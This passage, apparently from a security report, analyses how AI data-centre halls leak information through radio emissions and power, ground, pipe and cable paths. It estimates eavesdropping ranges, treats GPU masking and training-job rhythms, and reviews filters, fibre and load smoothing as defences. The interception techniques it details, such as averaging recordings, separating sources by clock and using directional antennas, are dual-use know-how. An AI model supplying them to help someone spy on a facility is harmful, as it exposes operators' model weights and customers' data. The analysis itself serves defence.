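Other differences would lengthen the range. The receivers were modest, and the one in the ModelSpy tests fitted in a 20-litre backpack. Someone in a parked van or a rented office could use a bigger antenna. The recordings were also short, averaging 0.12 seconds for ModelSpy. A hall may run the same model for months, so an eavesdropper could average many more recordings to reduce the noise.

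Larger models may also be easier to eavesdrop on. Xiao and colleagues found that the layers hardest to identify were mostly those that finished quickly, and Liang and colleagues got clearer signals from larger inputs. Large language models have long-running layers and repeat the same few types many times. Xiao and colleagues show emissions from a GPU running Llama and say the layers are detectable in them, but they report no accuracy. Interference rules also allow data-centre equipment to emit about 10 dB more than household equipment, which would triple the range if servers emitted the full amount allowed.

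A rough calculation of how these effects combine assumes that ModelSpy reached 6 metres with its panel antenna and that a server emits as much as a gaming computer.

| Step | Change in signal | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ModelSpy as tested | None | 6 m |
| Behind an ordinary outer wall | −20 dB | 0.6 m |
| With a dish 70 cm across | +10 dB | 1.9 m |
| After averaging 10,000 aligned runs by strength alone | +20 dB | 19 m |

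Without averaging, the eavesdropper would have to stand almost against the wall, since the nearest rack may be 2 metres inside it. Averaging 10,000 recordings of 0.12 seconds each would take 20 minutes of recording and could let them work from the far side of a road. Preserving the signal's phase as well might raise the gain to 40 dB and the distance to 190 metres, but the GPU's irregular clocks would make this very difficult.

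The calculation covers only the architecture of a network that the eavesdropper's software has learned to recognise. Its weakest assumption is that a server radiates as strongly as a gaming computer. If the server's emission were 20 dB weaker, the distance would fall from 19 metres to 1.9 metres, and if it were 10 dB stronger, the distance would rise to 60 metres.

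## Whether thousands of GPUs hide one another

Every public GPU experiment described so far recorded one card in one computer, but the cards in a hall run beside thousands of others. Jaikaran and Benson describe the masking this provides as a protective side benefit of cloud computing.

The idea is old. NSA's predecessor told stations to run at least ten teletypewriters at once to create, in NSA's words, "such a profusion of signals that interception and analysis would be difficult". Some experimental support comes from ModelSpy, which became less accurate when a Wi-Fi access point was transmitting, even outside the recorded band. Neighbouring GPUs of the same type emit inside that band, so they should interfere more at the same power.

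### One device among 10,000

Suppose that n devices emit equally, stand at the same distance from the receiver and do unrelated work. An eavesdropper who wants the signal from one of them has to treat the other n − 1 as noise:

SNR = S / (N + (n − 1)S)

Here S is the power that arrives from one device and N is the noise floor. With 10,000 devices whose signals are well above the noise floor, N hardly matters and the SNR approaches 1/9,999, or −40 dB. Stronger emissions would not raise it, because the neighbours' signals would grow by the same factor.

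In the reference case, the signal from a lone device equals the noise floor at 120 metres. The table compares that device with one in a group of 10,000 identical devices.

| Distance in open air | SNR of a lone device | SNR of one device among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 20 dB | −40 dB |
| 120 m | 0 dB | −40 dB |
| 1.2 km | −20 dB | −40 dB |
| 12 km | −40 dB | −43 dB |
| 120 km | −60 dB | −60 dB |

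Far enough away, the noise floor exceeds the combined power of all the devices, so the neighbours add almost nothing to the total noise. In the reference case this happens only beyond 12 km, which is too far for the free-space formula to be realistic. The figure is also high because it assumes that every device emits the full legal limit for a server, while eight GPUs usually share one server. If each device emitted 40 dB less than the limit, the distance would be 120 metres.

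Closer than the changeover, the SNR barely changes with distance, so an eavesdropper gains little by moving closer and the owner gains little from a wider boundary. A larger antenna doesn't help the eavesdropper either if it still takes in the whole hall. Shielding also has little effect at first. At 12 metres the neighbours' combined power is 60 dB above the noise floor, so another 60 dB of shielding would lower the SNR by only 3 dB. An owner therefore can't add 40 dB for masking to the walls' attenuation.

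Averaging can overcome masking if the signal repeats. At 120 metres, a lone device needs no averaging to reach an SNR of 0 dB, while one device among 10,000 needs 10,000 aligned copies. More generally, if M is the number of copies, the range in the reference case is

d = 120 × √(M − n + 1) metres

With 9,000 copies, an eavesdropper cannot recover the signal at any distance. With 10,000 the range is 120 metres, and with 20,000 it is 12 km. A real hall would not have such a sharp threshold, but in this model masking mainly determines how many copies an eavesdropper needs.

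How well the other GPUs hide one card depends on what the eavesdropper wants to learn. Ten thousand recordings as short as ModelSpy's take only 20 minutes, and averaging them gives a 40 dB gain if the eavesdropper can use the signal's phase. If only its strength can be averaged, the same gain needs 100 million recordings, which take more than four months. Horvath and colleagues used 2 million recordings to test single weights on a lone card a metre away. Ten thousand times as many would take over six years at 100 recordings a second, and few companies would keep a model in service that long.

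The formula also assumes that all of the target's emission carries data. If the data-bearing part is 30 dB weaker than the whole, and the neighbours' whole emission falls in the same band, the limit drops from −40 to −70 dB. The eavesdropper can probably avoid some of this loss by filtering out the neighbours' steady carriers, which occupy narrow lines. Only the neighbours' sidebands and other varying emissions then count as noise.

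### Near racks and narrow beams

A receiver outside a hall is closer to some devices than to others. The hall in the earlier example is 100 metres long and 30 metres deep, with the nearest rack 2 metres inside the long wall. If 10,000 equal devices fill it evenly and the receiver is outside the middle of that wall, the power from the nearest device compares with the power from the rest as follows.

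| Receiver's distance from the wall | Neighbours' combined power, relative to the nearest device | Highest possible SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 200 times | −23 dB |
| 10 m | 1,400 times | −32 dB |
| 100 m | 7,400 times | −39 dB |

Masking is therefore weakest for the devices that are already easiest to intercept. For the receiver at 10 metres, the limit is about −38 dB for a device at the centre of the hall and about −44 dB for one at the end of the front row. The calculation ignores losses in racks and the extra loss through a wall at a shallow angle, both of which would further strengthen the nearest device's signal relative to the others.

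A directional antenna excludes some of the neighbours. At 1 GHz, the reference case's 1.2-metre dish has a beam about 18 degrees wide. From 10 metres outside the wall, the beam would cover about 4 metres of the front row and whatever stands behind it. The neighbours' power would fall from 1,400 times that of the nearest device to about 190 times, and the limit would rise to −23 dB. From 100 metres, the limit would rise from −39 to about −34 dB. Beyond about 300 metres, the beam covers the whole hall, so the antenna no longer excludes any neighbours.

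Separating one rack from the next is much harder. The antenna's width must be roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the rack. For a rack 60 cm wide and 100 metres away, that is 50 metres at 1 GHz and 10 metres at 5 GHz. An eavesdropper could spread several small antennas over the same width and combine their recordings, but k antennas can cancel at most k − 1 unwanted sources.

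Xiao and colleagues proposed using multiple antennas but did not test them. The antennas might separate the signals of a few GPUs at different places in one machine's case. A few antennas could not isolate one GPU among thousands, but they might remove the strongest signals from its neighbours.

Someone may have tried directional interception decades ago. According to an NSA article, an officer inspecting the area around a small US cryptocentre in Japan in 1962 found a hidden antenna at a hospital about 100 feet away. All the television antennas on the hospital's roof pointed towards Tokyo except one, which pointed at the cryptocentre. The article gives no information on what, if anything, either antenna picked up.

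Neighbours in the same rack mask a GPU most dependably, because they share its distance and direction from the antenna. Seven equal neighbours in an eight-GPU server limit the SNR to about −8 dB, and 31 neighbours in a rack of four such servers limit it to about −15 dB. These limits protect much less than −40 dB would, but an eavesdropper with antennas outside the building can do little to remove them.

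### Frequencies and clocks

In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), Van Eck described eavesdropping research at the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company. He considered filling a room with terminals as a defence but rejected it on the basis of experiments. A terminal radiates most at the frequencies where its circuits resonate, and these differed even between two units of the same type, so a receiver could tune to one unit in the cluster. He does not say how many terminals the experiments used or how far away the receiver was.

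This should also apply to servers, because small differences in cables and panels change how a chassis radiates. If one server emitted 20 dB more than its neighbours at some frequency, its limit there would be −20 dB instead of −40 dB, and the eavesdropper would need a hundredth as many copies. But only about 1,000 separate 1 MHz channels fit between 30 MHz and 1 GHz, so 10,000 devices could not each dominate one.

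An eavesdropper can also separate the devices by their clocks. Each server has its own oscillator, and two oscillators that differ by 10 parts per million drift a microsecond apart every tenth of a second. When a receiver aligns its copies to one server's timing, the neighbours' signals fall in a different position in each copy and average out like ordinary noise.

Spread-spectrum clocking may make it easier to separate the cards' signals. If neighbouring cards start their sweeps at unrelated moments, a receiver that follows one card's sweep could combine all of that card's spectral lines while the neighbours' power stayed spread out. Some mobile networks separate callers in a similar way. The ideal gain would be about 21 dB for the 121 lines in the consumer-card tests, but only if the eavesdropper could follow the sweep closely enough.

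The owner could remove the timing differences by driving every machine from one clock. In a 2003 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, Dave Emery suggested this for all the monitors in an office. Interference from neighbouring monitors would then have the same timing as the target's signal and would never average out. Reinhold (2003), in *Active Countermeasures Against Tempest Attacks*, replied that this would be difficult, because one pixel lasted about 14 nanoseconds and a signal takes about a nanosecond to travel a foot. He also said the building's windows would radiate differently for each monitor, so an eavesdropper might tell them apart by driving a van around outside. Even an eavesdropper who couldn't separate the monitors would have the sum of all the screens, which Reinhold thought was probably no more secure than a message enciphered with the text of a book.

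This was an informal discussion with no measurements, but its point about timing matters for a hall. Averaging cancels the emissions of unrelated neighbouring GPUs, but not of those that repeat in exact step with the target.

### Neighbours are not designed noise

Noise designed to hide a signal would be unpredictable, always present, and matched to the signal in frequency and direction. Emissions from neighbouring GPUs have these properties only by chance. The number of active GPUs also changes as jobs finish and servers go down for maintenance. If only 100 of the 10,000 devices were active at night, the limit would be −20 dB. An eavesdropper could wait for that moment, so the owner has to plan for the quietest hour.

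Neighbours' emissions also have regular patterns. An eavesdropper who has learned what a server emits when idle or running a common model could estimate and subtract those patterns. The −40 dB limit assumes that nobody can do this.

Masking on the GPU itself avoids most of these weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy neural networks on the same GPU as the sensitive one, and cite an earlier study that found this effective. The dummy and real work run in the same place and on the same clock, so aiming an antenna or tuning a receiver can't separate them. But the dummy work takes up computing time, and the researchers warn that the cost to an AI company could be considerable. They also consider jamming, but noise strong enough to cover the GPU's emissions between 5 and 6 GHz would disrupt Wi-Fi.

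Emery also suggested placing a monitor that showed unimportant data, modified to radiate 10 or 20 dB more, beside each sensitive one. Reinhold doubted that this would help much, since he had heard that effective TEMPEST shielding needed 100 dB or more. The same calculation as above suggests that it would give little protection against a repeating signal. If the neighbour is 20 dB stronger, the eavesdropper needs 100 copies of the signal, and a screen that refreshes 60 times a second provides them in under two seconds.

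### When GPUs work in step

The masking formula assumes that the devices do unrelated work, which is usually not true of large training jobs. In synchronous training, each GPU processes its share of the data, and then all of them exchange results and update the model's weights before the next step begins. Many compute units are idle during the exchange, so activity falls across the whole job at once and rises again when the next step starts.

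When GPUs vary their emissions together, the variations add up, while unrelated variations partly cancel. If 10,000 GPUs each vary their emission by 10 per cent at unrelated times, the total varies by only about 0.1 per cent, compared with the full 10 per cent if they vary together.

A small change to the masking formula shows how few GPUs this takes. Let k of the n GPUs vary in step and the rest independently, and let S now be the power of the variation that one GPU causes in the receiver's measurement of signal strength. The k variations add directly, so together they have k² times the power of one:

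SNR = k²S / (N + (n − k)S)

With k = 1 this is the masking formula. Where N is small, 100 GPUs running in step among 10,000 have an SNR of about 0 dB, and 1,000 have about 20 dB. So a pattern shared by 1 per cent of the hall is about as strong as the combined variation of all the other GPUs. In general, about √n GPUs must run in step to reach 0 dB.

The GPUs' carriers drift in and out of phase with one another, so their combined strength fluctuates even when the workload is steady. Averaging for t seconds over a bandwidth of B hertz reduces the fluctuation to about 1/√(Bt) of the total. With a bandwidth of 1 MHz, that is about 0.3 per cent over a tenth of a second, 3 per cent over a millisecond and 30 per cent over 10 microseconds. A 10 per cent dip in strength lasting a tenth of a second would therefore stand out clearly in a single training step, but one lasting 10 microseconds would show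 only after the eavesdropper averaged many steps.

In open air, the distance at which the hall's total emission equals the noise floor grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. For 10,000 GPUs it is 100 times greater, rising from 120 metres to 12 km in the reference case, the same changeover distance as before. For a receiver 1.5 metres above flat ground, the ground reflection reduces it to about 1.2 km, or about 390 metres if the servers also emit 20 dB less than the law allows. These distances are probably too high because they assume that every device emits at the assumed level within the same 1 MHz. The growth with the number of GPUs is more reliable than the distances.

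Engineers encountered a small version of this effect in the 1950s. The NSA describes an attempt to protect teletypewriters by making all their relays operate at once, so that each character produced one spike instead of five. But the spike was the sum of the relays' signals, so its size still varied with the character, and analysts could read it quickly.

In a training hall, the combined emissions mainly reveal the job's rhythm. An eavesdropper could learn when the job started, how long each step takes, and when it paused or restarted after a failure. Two jobs with different step times would appear as two separate rhythms, and a ten-minute recording could distinguish them if their frequencies differed by as little as 0.002 cycles a second. An owner can make the rhythm fainter by overlapping the data exchange between chips with computation, or by giving the chips filler work while they wait.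 The same swings in activity also change the current the hall draws, so the rhythm can also leave the hall along its power cables.

The sum may also reveal some of the model's architecture. If many copies of the model process their data in step, they run the same layer at nearly the same time, and the layer's memory traffic adds up across them. The copies would have to stay aligned to within a fraction of the layer's duration, so layers that last many milliseconds are more likely to show up in the sum than short ones, which the flicker would also hide.

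Splitting a model into a pipeline, with different layers on different GPUs, would help the GPUs hide one another. Xiao and colleagues expect each GPU to emit a distinct signal. With ten stages, a tenth of the GPUs would work on each stage, and all the stages would run in step. As in Emery's proposal for monitors, averaging would not remove the signals of the other nine stages, because they would repeat with the same timing every time. The eavesdropper would need another method, such as using several antennas, to separate the stages. The mixture might still be informative, because the stages of a language model consist of the same few types of layer.

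### Copies of the same weights

Weights are harder to assess, because thousands of GPUs may hold identical copies. Parallel calculations usually make a weight harder to recover by adding noise, but Horvath and colleagues found that some can make recovery easier if they use the same weight.

The researchers probed the small Jetson module at close range. One instruction on it multiplied each group of weights by 16 different inputs at once. The researchers predicted the combined effect of all 16 results and looked for that total in the recording. This method needed at most about 300,000 recordings per weight on average, compared with millions for *BarraCUDA*. They could also add up results that used the same weight at different times, and their best case, just over 10,000 recordings, came from combining three such sets of results.

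In principle the same method could extend to separate GPUs. The paper does not discuss this, so what follows is an extrapolation. Suppose that r GPUs run the same layer of the same model on different inputs, in step. Let v be the power of the variation that depends on the target weight in one GPU, and u the power of everything else that varies in that GPU. If the eavesdropper knows all the inputs, they can predict the total effect of the weight across all r GPUs, and

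SNR = rv / (N + ru)

Close to the hall, where the noise floor N is small, r cancels and the SNR is v/u, the same as for one GPU, so the other copies do not mask the weight. Far away, where the noise floor is higher than the combined emissions of all the GPUs, the SNR is r times as high as for one GPU.

If the eavesdropper knows only one GPU's inputs, the other copies act as noise, and close to the hall the SNR falls to about v/(ru). With 10,000 copies, the loss is 40 dB. Whether the copies hide the weight or help expose it therefore depends on how many of the inputs the eavesdropper knows.

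In practice, an eavesdropper would rarely know enough of the inputs. Requests to a commercial service come from many customers, and a company's training data is usually secret. An eavesdropper who is also a customer would know their own requests but could not control which server received them or when. Horvath and colleagues chose the inputs and repeated them within each batch. An eavesdropper would be far from those conditions on a service that mixes requests from different customers and limits bulk repeats.

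Timing is a second obstacle. The far-field tests recorded a band 2 MHz wide, so the copies would have to line up to within about half a microsecond. Radio waves take a third of a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall, which leaves little room for timing differences between the servers. Synchronous training aligns the GPUs at the end of each step, but it is unlikely to keep them within half a microsecond of each other throughout the step.

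Each of a hall's two main uses also lacks either the alignment or the repetition that the calculation requires. Training keeps the copies roughly synchronized but changes the weights after every step, so the eavesdropper can't collect millions of recordings of the same value. Serving customers keeps the weights fixed for weeks or months, but each server handles its requests at its own pace. Adding up copies across GPUs is therefore a theoretical possibility and a much smaller concern than the rhythm of a training job.

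### Which secrets the crowd protects

How well thousands of GPUs hide one another depends mostly on whether the information is specific to one device or common to many. The table assumes 10,000 GPUs in an ordinary building.

| Information | Shared by other GPUs? | Effect of the other GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the hall is running | Yes | Exposes it, since the total emission grows with every device |
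| Start, pauses and step time of a training job | Yes, by the whole job | Exposes them once about 100 GPUs vary in step |
| Architecture of a model in synchronous training | Partly | May expose long layers, while pipeline stages blur one another |
| Architecture of a model on one server | No | Hides it by roughly 23 to 40 dB, less if the eavesdropper can separate sources or average runs |
| A customer's text | No | Hides it well, because the text usually passes through once |
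| An encryption key used by one server | Usually not | Hides a single use, but thousands of aligned uses could undo this |
| Model weights | Yes, by every copy | Hides them unless the eavesdropper knows the inputs and the copies run in step |

Masking protects a customer's text the most, because the eavesdropper gets only one copy and so can't average out the noise. It protects servers in the front row less, so an owner relying on masking would do better to put the servers that handle sensitive requests near the middle of the hall.

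Jaikaran and Benson's claim concerns cloud computing, where many customers run unrelated jobs in the same building. Such a hall comes close to meeting the conditions of the masking formula. If one company fills the hall with a single training job, most of the neighbouring GPUs do the same work at the same time, which makes the job easier to detect from a distance.

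## Signals carried out on power lines, pipes and cables

A fence keeps receivers away from a hall, but power cables, ground wires, cooling pipes and data lines can carry signals past it. The power cable matters most for a hall that runs one large training job, because the accelerators work in step and make the current drawn by the whole site rise and fall.

### From the chip to the distribution unit

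When an accelerator finishes its share of a training step, it waits for the others and its power draw falls sharply. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) lists a maximum of 700 watts for Nvidia's H100 and about 100 watts when it is idle. In the H200 measurement described earlier, most of the power variation that got past the accelerator's board was below 20 kHz. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes extra capacitors inside the server that keep swings lasting microseconds to milliseconds from reaching the power supply.

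The power supply then smooths the load further. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint review by an independent researcher, reports that a supply holds its input current for one or two mains cycles. A whole site therefore takes at least about 50 milliseconds to change its load, although a single GPU can change its own in microseconds.

The supply also adds a signal of its own. Its power factor correction circuit, which makes the current follow the shape of the mains voltage, switches tens of thousands of times a second and leaves a ripple on the power line. Gupta, Talukder and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI*, describe a server's current as

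i(t) = a₁(t)cos(2πf₀t) + a₂(t)cos(2πf₀t)cos(2πfₚt)

where f₀ is the mains frequency and fₚ the switching frequency. The first term delivers the power. The second is the ripple, which is much smaller and grows with the server's load, so it acts as a carrier that the load modulates.

Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, showed that one tenant of a shared data centre could use this ripple to follow the other tenants' load. In a prototype with 13 servers, the ripple appeared near 64, 66 and 70 kHz, depending on the type of power supply, and the correlation between its strength and the other tenants' power use was above 0.9. The slow drop in voltage as the load rises was useless for this purpose because it was only a few millivolts, while the output of the backup supply varied by up to 5 volts.

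With one voltage sensor, Gupta and colleagues estimated the power of each of ten servers with an average error below 7 per cent over five days. They could distinguish the servers because even power supplies from the same batch switch at frequencies a few tens of hertz apart. The frequencies of thousands of servers on one circuit would crowd together, but a power distribution unit usually feeds far fewer.

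Neither experiment used AI servers. In many AI racks, power supplies on shared shelves feed all the servers through one direct-current busbar, a thick metal bar that runs the height of the rack. The ripple then follows the rack's total load. Gupta and colleagues note that their method cannot separate servers behind a common supply and does not work in data centres that distribute direct current.

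The ripple doesn't travel far. The next stage, the distribution unit, supplies a group of racks and usually contains a transformer. Gupta and colleagues treat this transformer as a filter that blocks high frequencies, and they would need a separate sensor for each phase of each unit. The ripple is therefore mainly exposed to another tenant on the same circuit or someone with access to the electrical room.

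### From the backup supply to the grid

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) feeds the distribution unit and, during an outage, powers the site from batteries until the generators start. The most common large type, the double-conversion UPS, turns the incoming alternating current into direct current and back. It generates a new sine wave as its output, and ripple from the servers has to pass through both conversions to reach the grid.

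Slow changes in load pass straight through the UPS, because it must draw as much power as it delivers. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models the server supply and the UPS as two filters in series. Putting the paper's numbers into its formula gives the size of a load swing after each stage, as a share of the original.

| Load swings per second | After the server supply | After the server supply and UPS |
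|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 101% |
| 10 | 110% | 124% |
| 100 | 47% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.07% |

The values above 100 per cent come from control circuits that overshoot slightly near their own response speed. The figures come from a model with typical settings that ignores stray coupling around the converters, so a real site may leak more at the higher frequencies. Some operators run the UPS in an "eco mode" that bypasses the converters to save energy. The middle column then describes the site better, and almost five times as much of a 100 Hz swing reaches the grid.

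The site's main transformer hardly weakens the slow rhythm in the hall's power draw. A load that rises and falls once a second varies the strength of the 50 Hz current, which creates sidebands at 49 and 51 Hz, and a transformer built for 50 Hz passes them with almost no loss.

### Why metres matter less on a wire

In open air, a signal spreads over an ever larger area. A wire guides it instead, so the loss in decibels grows in proportion to the length:

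loss in dB = αd

where α depends on the cable and the frequency. As an illustration, take a cable that loses 5 dB per kilometre at the ripple's frequency. Moving the receiver from 100 to 200 metres along it costs half a decibel, compared with 6 dB in the far field in open air and 18 dB in the near field. A filter that removes 100 dB does as much as 20 kilometres of this cable.

The slow rhythm depends even less on length. At 1 Hz the wavelength is 300,000 km, so the local network rises and falls together. If a site's load swings by ΔP, the voltage at a point it shares with other customers changes by a fraction of at most about

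ΔV/V = ΔP/S

where S is the power that the grid could deliver into a short circuit at that point, a standard measure of the grid's strength. The real change is usually several times smaller, because the grid's impedance is mostly inductive. Using the H100 figures and a supply efficiency of 90 per cent, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* calculates a swing of 667 watts per GPU, or 6.7 megawatts for 10,000. At a substation with a short-circuit power of 1,000 megavolt-amperes, the voltage would change by at most 0.7 per cent. At a transmission substation 20 times as strong, it would change by at most 0.03 per cent.

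Customers on the same substation should therefore see much the same change whether they are 500 metres or 5 km away. A neighbour across the road on a different substation sees less, because the signal must pass up through one transformer and down through another, and the stronger part of the grid between them weakens it.

With permission, Alexakis and colleagues made several processor nodes on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers switch between high and low load once a second. They measured the voltage in their own laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation. It rose and fell by 0.2 volts at the same rate, which would be about 0.09 per cent of a 230-volt supply. The test used only a small share of the machine, whose batteries and flywheels probably weakened the signal too. But the researchers chose the pattern and knew when it started, which makes a weak signal much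 easier to find.

### Legal limits on conducted emissions

Section 15.107 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) limits the radio-frequency voltage that digital equipment may put onto the public power line between 150 kHz and 30 MHz. The figures in the table come from emcweb and FindLaw and are in decibels relative to one microvolt.

| Frequency | Class A, average | Class A, quasi-peak | Class B, average |
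|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15–0.5 MHz | 66 | 79 | 56 falling to 46 |
| 0.5–5 MHz | 60 | 73 | 46 |
| 5–30 MHz | 60 | 73 | 50 |

The quasi-peak limit applies to a reading that weights bursts more heavily the more often they repeat. An average of 60 dBµV is 1 millivolt, which is 0.02 microwatts (−47 dBm) across the test network's 50 ohms. CISPR 32 sets the same Class A limits for mains connections.

These rules set no limit below 150 kHz, so a power supply that switches at 70 kHz can put ripple on the line at both 70 kHz and twice that frequency, 140 kHz, without breaking them. The filter at a server's input follows the same threshold. Gupta and colleagues report that it removes components above 150 kHz, and that the signals they used to measure each server's load lay below that. Separate limits on mains harmonics, the multiples of 50 or 60 Hz, generally stop at about 2 kHz, so few binding limits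 apply between 2 and 150 kHz.

Like the limits on radiated signals, the limits on conducted signals apply to products, not halls. They also do not cover the rhythm of a training job, which is far below their frequency range.

### Training runs seen from the grid

The best public measurements of how a training job's power draw varies come from the companies that run such jobs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a large job on H100 servers. Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. In extreme cases, a large job swings the load of a single data centre by tens of megawatts. Nvidia's GPUs can also exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds when work resumes, but these peaks should not normally get past the rack's power supplies.

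Utilities have seen similar patterns from outside the data centres. Cheerla reports that Dominion Energy, which supplies the data centres of northern Virginia, found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz in a year of grid recordings. It came from data-centre workloads that rose and fell about every 2.5 seconds, though engineers first mistook it for a grid stability fault. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites other monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz.

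Some detail within a training step may also reach the grid. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the compute phase, on top of the slower cycle. Those near 5 or 10 Hz would pass through the UPS without loss, according to the model of Alexakis and colleagues.

Other jobs in the building can hide the rhythm, much as they do over the air. In the same researchers' simulations, a site's load swung by 58 per cent of its average when it ran a single training job, and by 12 per cent when many jobs with different step times shared the site. But the swing was 29 per cent when three jobs carried 40 per cent of the load, so three large customers can undo much of the protection that many small ones provide.

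An oscillation on the grid doesn't always come from a job. Dominion also recorded one at 14.7 Hz that lasted about two hours, and the site's owner traced it to the input stage of its UPS units. Cheerla adds that a site that cuts its workload can look the same from the grid as one that has switched to backup power.

Reports of distorted mains voltage near data centres are even weaker evidence. Distortion arises when electronic loads draw current that isn't a smooth sine wave. Whisker Labs measures it with about a million sensors in homes. According to Data Center Dynamics, more than half of the worst-affected homes are within 20 miles of significant data-centre activity. CleanTechnica reports that in Prince William County, Virginia, about 6 per cent of 1,100 sensors showed distortion above 8 per cent, nearly all within 7 miles of data centres. In York County, more than 80 miles from the nearest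 major cluster, the average was below 3 per cent.

Dominion says it has not observed such levels, and Energy Connects' *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* lists extreme weather, rising demand and ageing equipment among the strains on the grid. Even if data centres cause the distortion, it reflects how much electronic equipment is running nearby, so it would not show an outsider what one hall is doing.

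### What an outsider can learn from the load

Someone who can record the voltage at a shared substation could probably learn when a large training job starts, how long its steps take and when it pauses, just as they could from the radiated rhythm. Some pauses may come from saving checkpoints, copies of the model that the job can restart from. A utility can learn more because it measures the site's own current, and it may already keep the recordings. Over months, such a record might reveal how often a company starts new runs and how large they are.

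No public experiment has recovered a model's architecture, its weights, a customer's text or an encryption key from power signals outside a building. The experiments that got closest to the data measured the signal before the server's power supply had smoothed out the fast changes that carry data. Maia and colleagues, for example, read a network's layers from a GPU's power cable. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2024), in *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability*, found data-dependent variation in the supply voltage on a chip and on a circuit board.

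Channel capacity, the measure that Tanaka used, gives a rough upper limit on the leak. A channel 100 Hz wide with an SNR of 40 dB can carry at most about 1,300 bits a second. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights holds 8 trillion bits, which would take 190 years to pass through it, even if the load varied only with the weights. A 256-bit key could pass through in a fifth of a second, but it is safer than that time suggests because the power that depends on the key is tiny, and the supply averages it with the power used for everything else the server does.

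### Ground wires, pipes, trays and data lines

Conductors that carry no power can pick up a signal from cables that run beside them. When a current I at frequency f flows in one conductor, the voltage it induces in a neighbour is

V = 2πfMI

where M, the mutual inductance, grows with the length over which the two run side by side. If M is 1 microhenry, which is plausible for about 10 metres, a ripple of 10 milliamps at 70 kHz induces 4.4 millivolts. The same current at 1 Hz induces 0.06 microvolts. Pipes and trays are therefore more likely to pick up the switching ripple and radio-frequency signals than the rhythm of a training job. They may also bypass the transformers and the UPS, so what they pick up can leave the building without any of the filtering on the power line.

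A ground wire gets its signal more directly. The filter in a power supply has capacitors that divert high-frequency current to ground. A typical 4.7-nanofarad capacitor has an impedance of about 680,000 ohms at 50 Hz but only about 480 ohms at 70 kHz. The filter therefore keeps the ripple off the power line partly by moving it onto the ground wire, which connects the racks to the building's steel and to electrodes in the soil. If the owner filters the power cables but lets a separate ground wire leave the protected area, the signal can still escape along that wire.

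Liquid-cooled racks need pipes that run from the hall to coolers outdoors. A section of plastic pipe interrupts the metal path. The water inside still conducts, but a metre of it in a pipe 5 cm across has a resistance of thousands of ohms, compared with a small fraction of an ohm for metal. In a shielded room, a plastic pipe leaves a hole in the shield. A metal sleeve 5 cm wide around the pipe blocks radio waves up to about 3.5 GHz when it contains air, but only up to about 400 MHz when it contains water, which slows the waves about ninefold. Water also absorbs radio waves at 1 GHz, so a long sleeve still weakens them. Welding a metal pipe to the shield all the way round avoids the hole and leads the current on the pipe's surface into the shield.

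M is largest where power and data cables run together over long distances, as they do in metal cable trays. A tray that continues through a wall can also carry a signal out itself. Installers can address this much as they do for pipes, by stopping the tray at the wall and bonding its end to the shield or the ground there. There appears to be no public measurement of how much signal a data centre's trays, pipes or ground wires carry past its walls.

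Copper data lines are harder to protect because a filter that blocks high frequencies would also block the signals they are meant to carry (Currie 2023, *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*). Currie, a director of the filter manufacturer MPE, considers signals picked up by cables a more critical threat than direct radiation because cables carry them so efficiently. He writes that someone with sensitive enough equipment could interpret a computer's disturbances on the mains from several miles away, but he reports no test. He also lists telephone lines and building-management wiring, which an owner can easily forget when checking the main network connections.

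### What filters, fibre and smoothing achieve

A power-line filter lets the 50 or 60 Hz current through and blocks higher frequencies. Currie gives the industry benchmark as 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz for filters on a building's supply, and 60 dB from 100 kHz to 1 GHz for filters on a single piece of equipment. MPE makes filters for currents up to 4,800 amps. A filter that met the 100 dB benchmark would cut the ripple that Islam and Ren measured to a hundred-thousandth of its voltage. Ordinary interference filters are designed for frequencies up to about 30 MHz and become ineffective well below the gigahertz range.

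The filter must be in the wall of the shielded area. If it is in the open hall, the cable beyond it can pick up the signals again. Filters also waste some power, take up space and leak current to ground.

Fibre stops data lines from carrying signals out only if the cable contains no metal. Metal armour, strengthening wires or the tracer wire used to locate a buried cable can carry a signal as a pipe does. A cable made only of glass and plastic can enter a shielded room through a metal tube 1 cm wide and 5 cm long, which blocks radio waves up to well above 10 GHz. The equipment that converts light to electrical signals stays inside the shield.

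None of this hides the rhythm of a training job, because no filter can pass the 50 Hz current and remove the sidebands at 49 and 51 Hz. Owners have to smooth the load instead, and many will have to do so anyway. NVIDIA says sudden load changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers, and some utilities set limits. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a US utility, caps a site's power variation at 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, measured in steps of 0.1 Hz. That limit protects the grid, but a site that met it could still swing by more than the 6.7 megawatts calculated above for 10,000 GPUs.

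The GPUs can do some of the smoothing. Nvidia's GB200 can hold its power above a set floor while it waits for data. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90 per cent of rated power for a real job and found that the job used 10.5 per cent more energy. Brief peaks above rated power remain, so each GPU's power still varies by at least 20 per cent of its rating. The H100 figures imply a swing of about 86 per cent without smoothing, so the floor weakens the signal by roughly 13 dB. Software can also fill the gaps with dummy work, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes.

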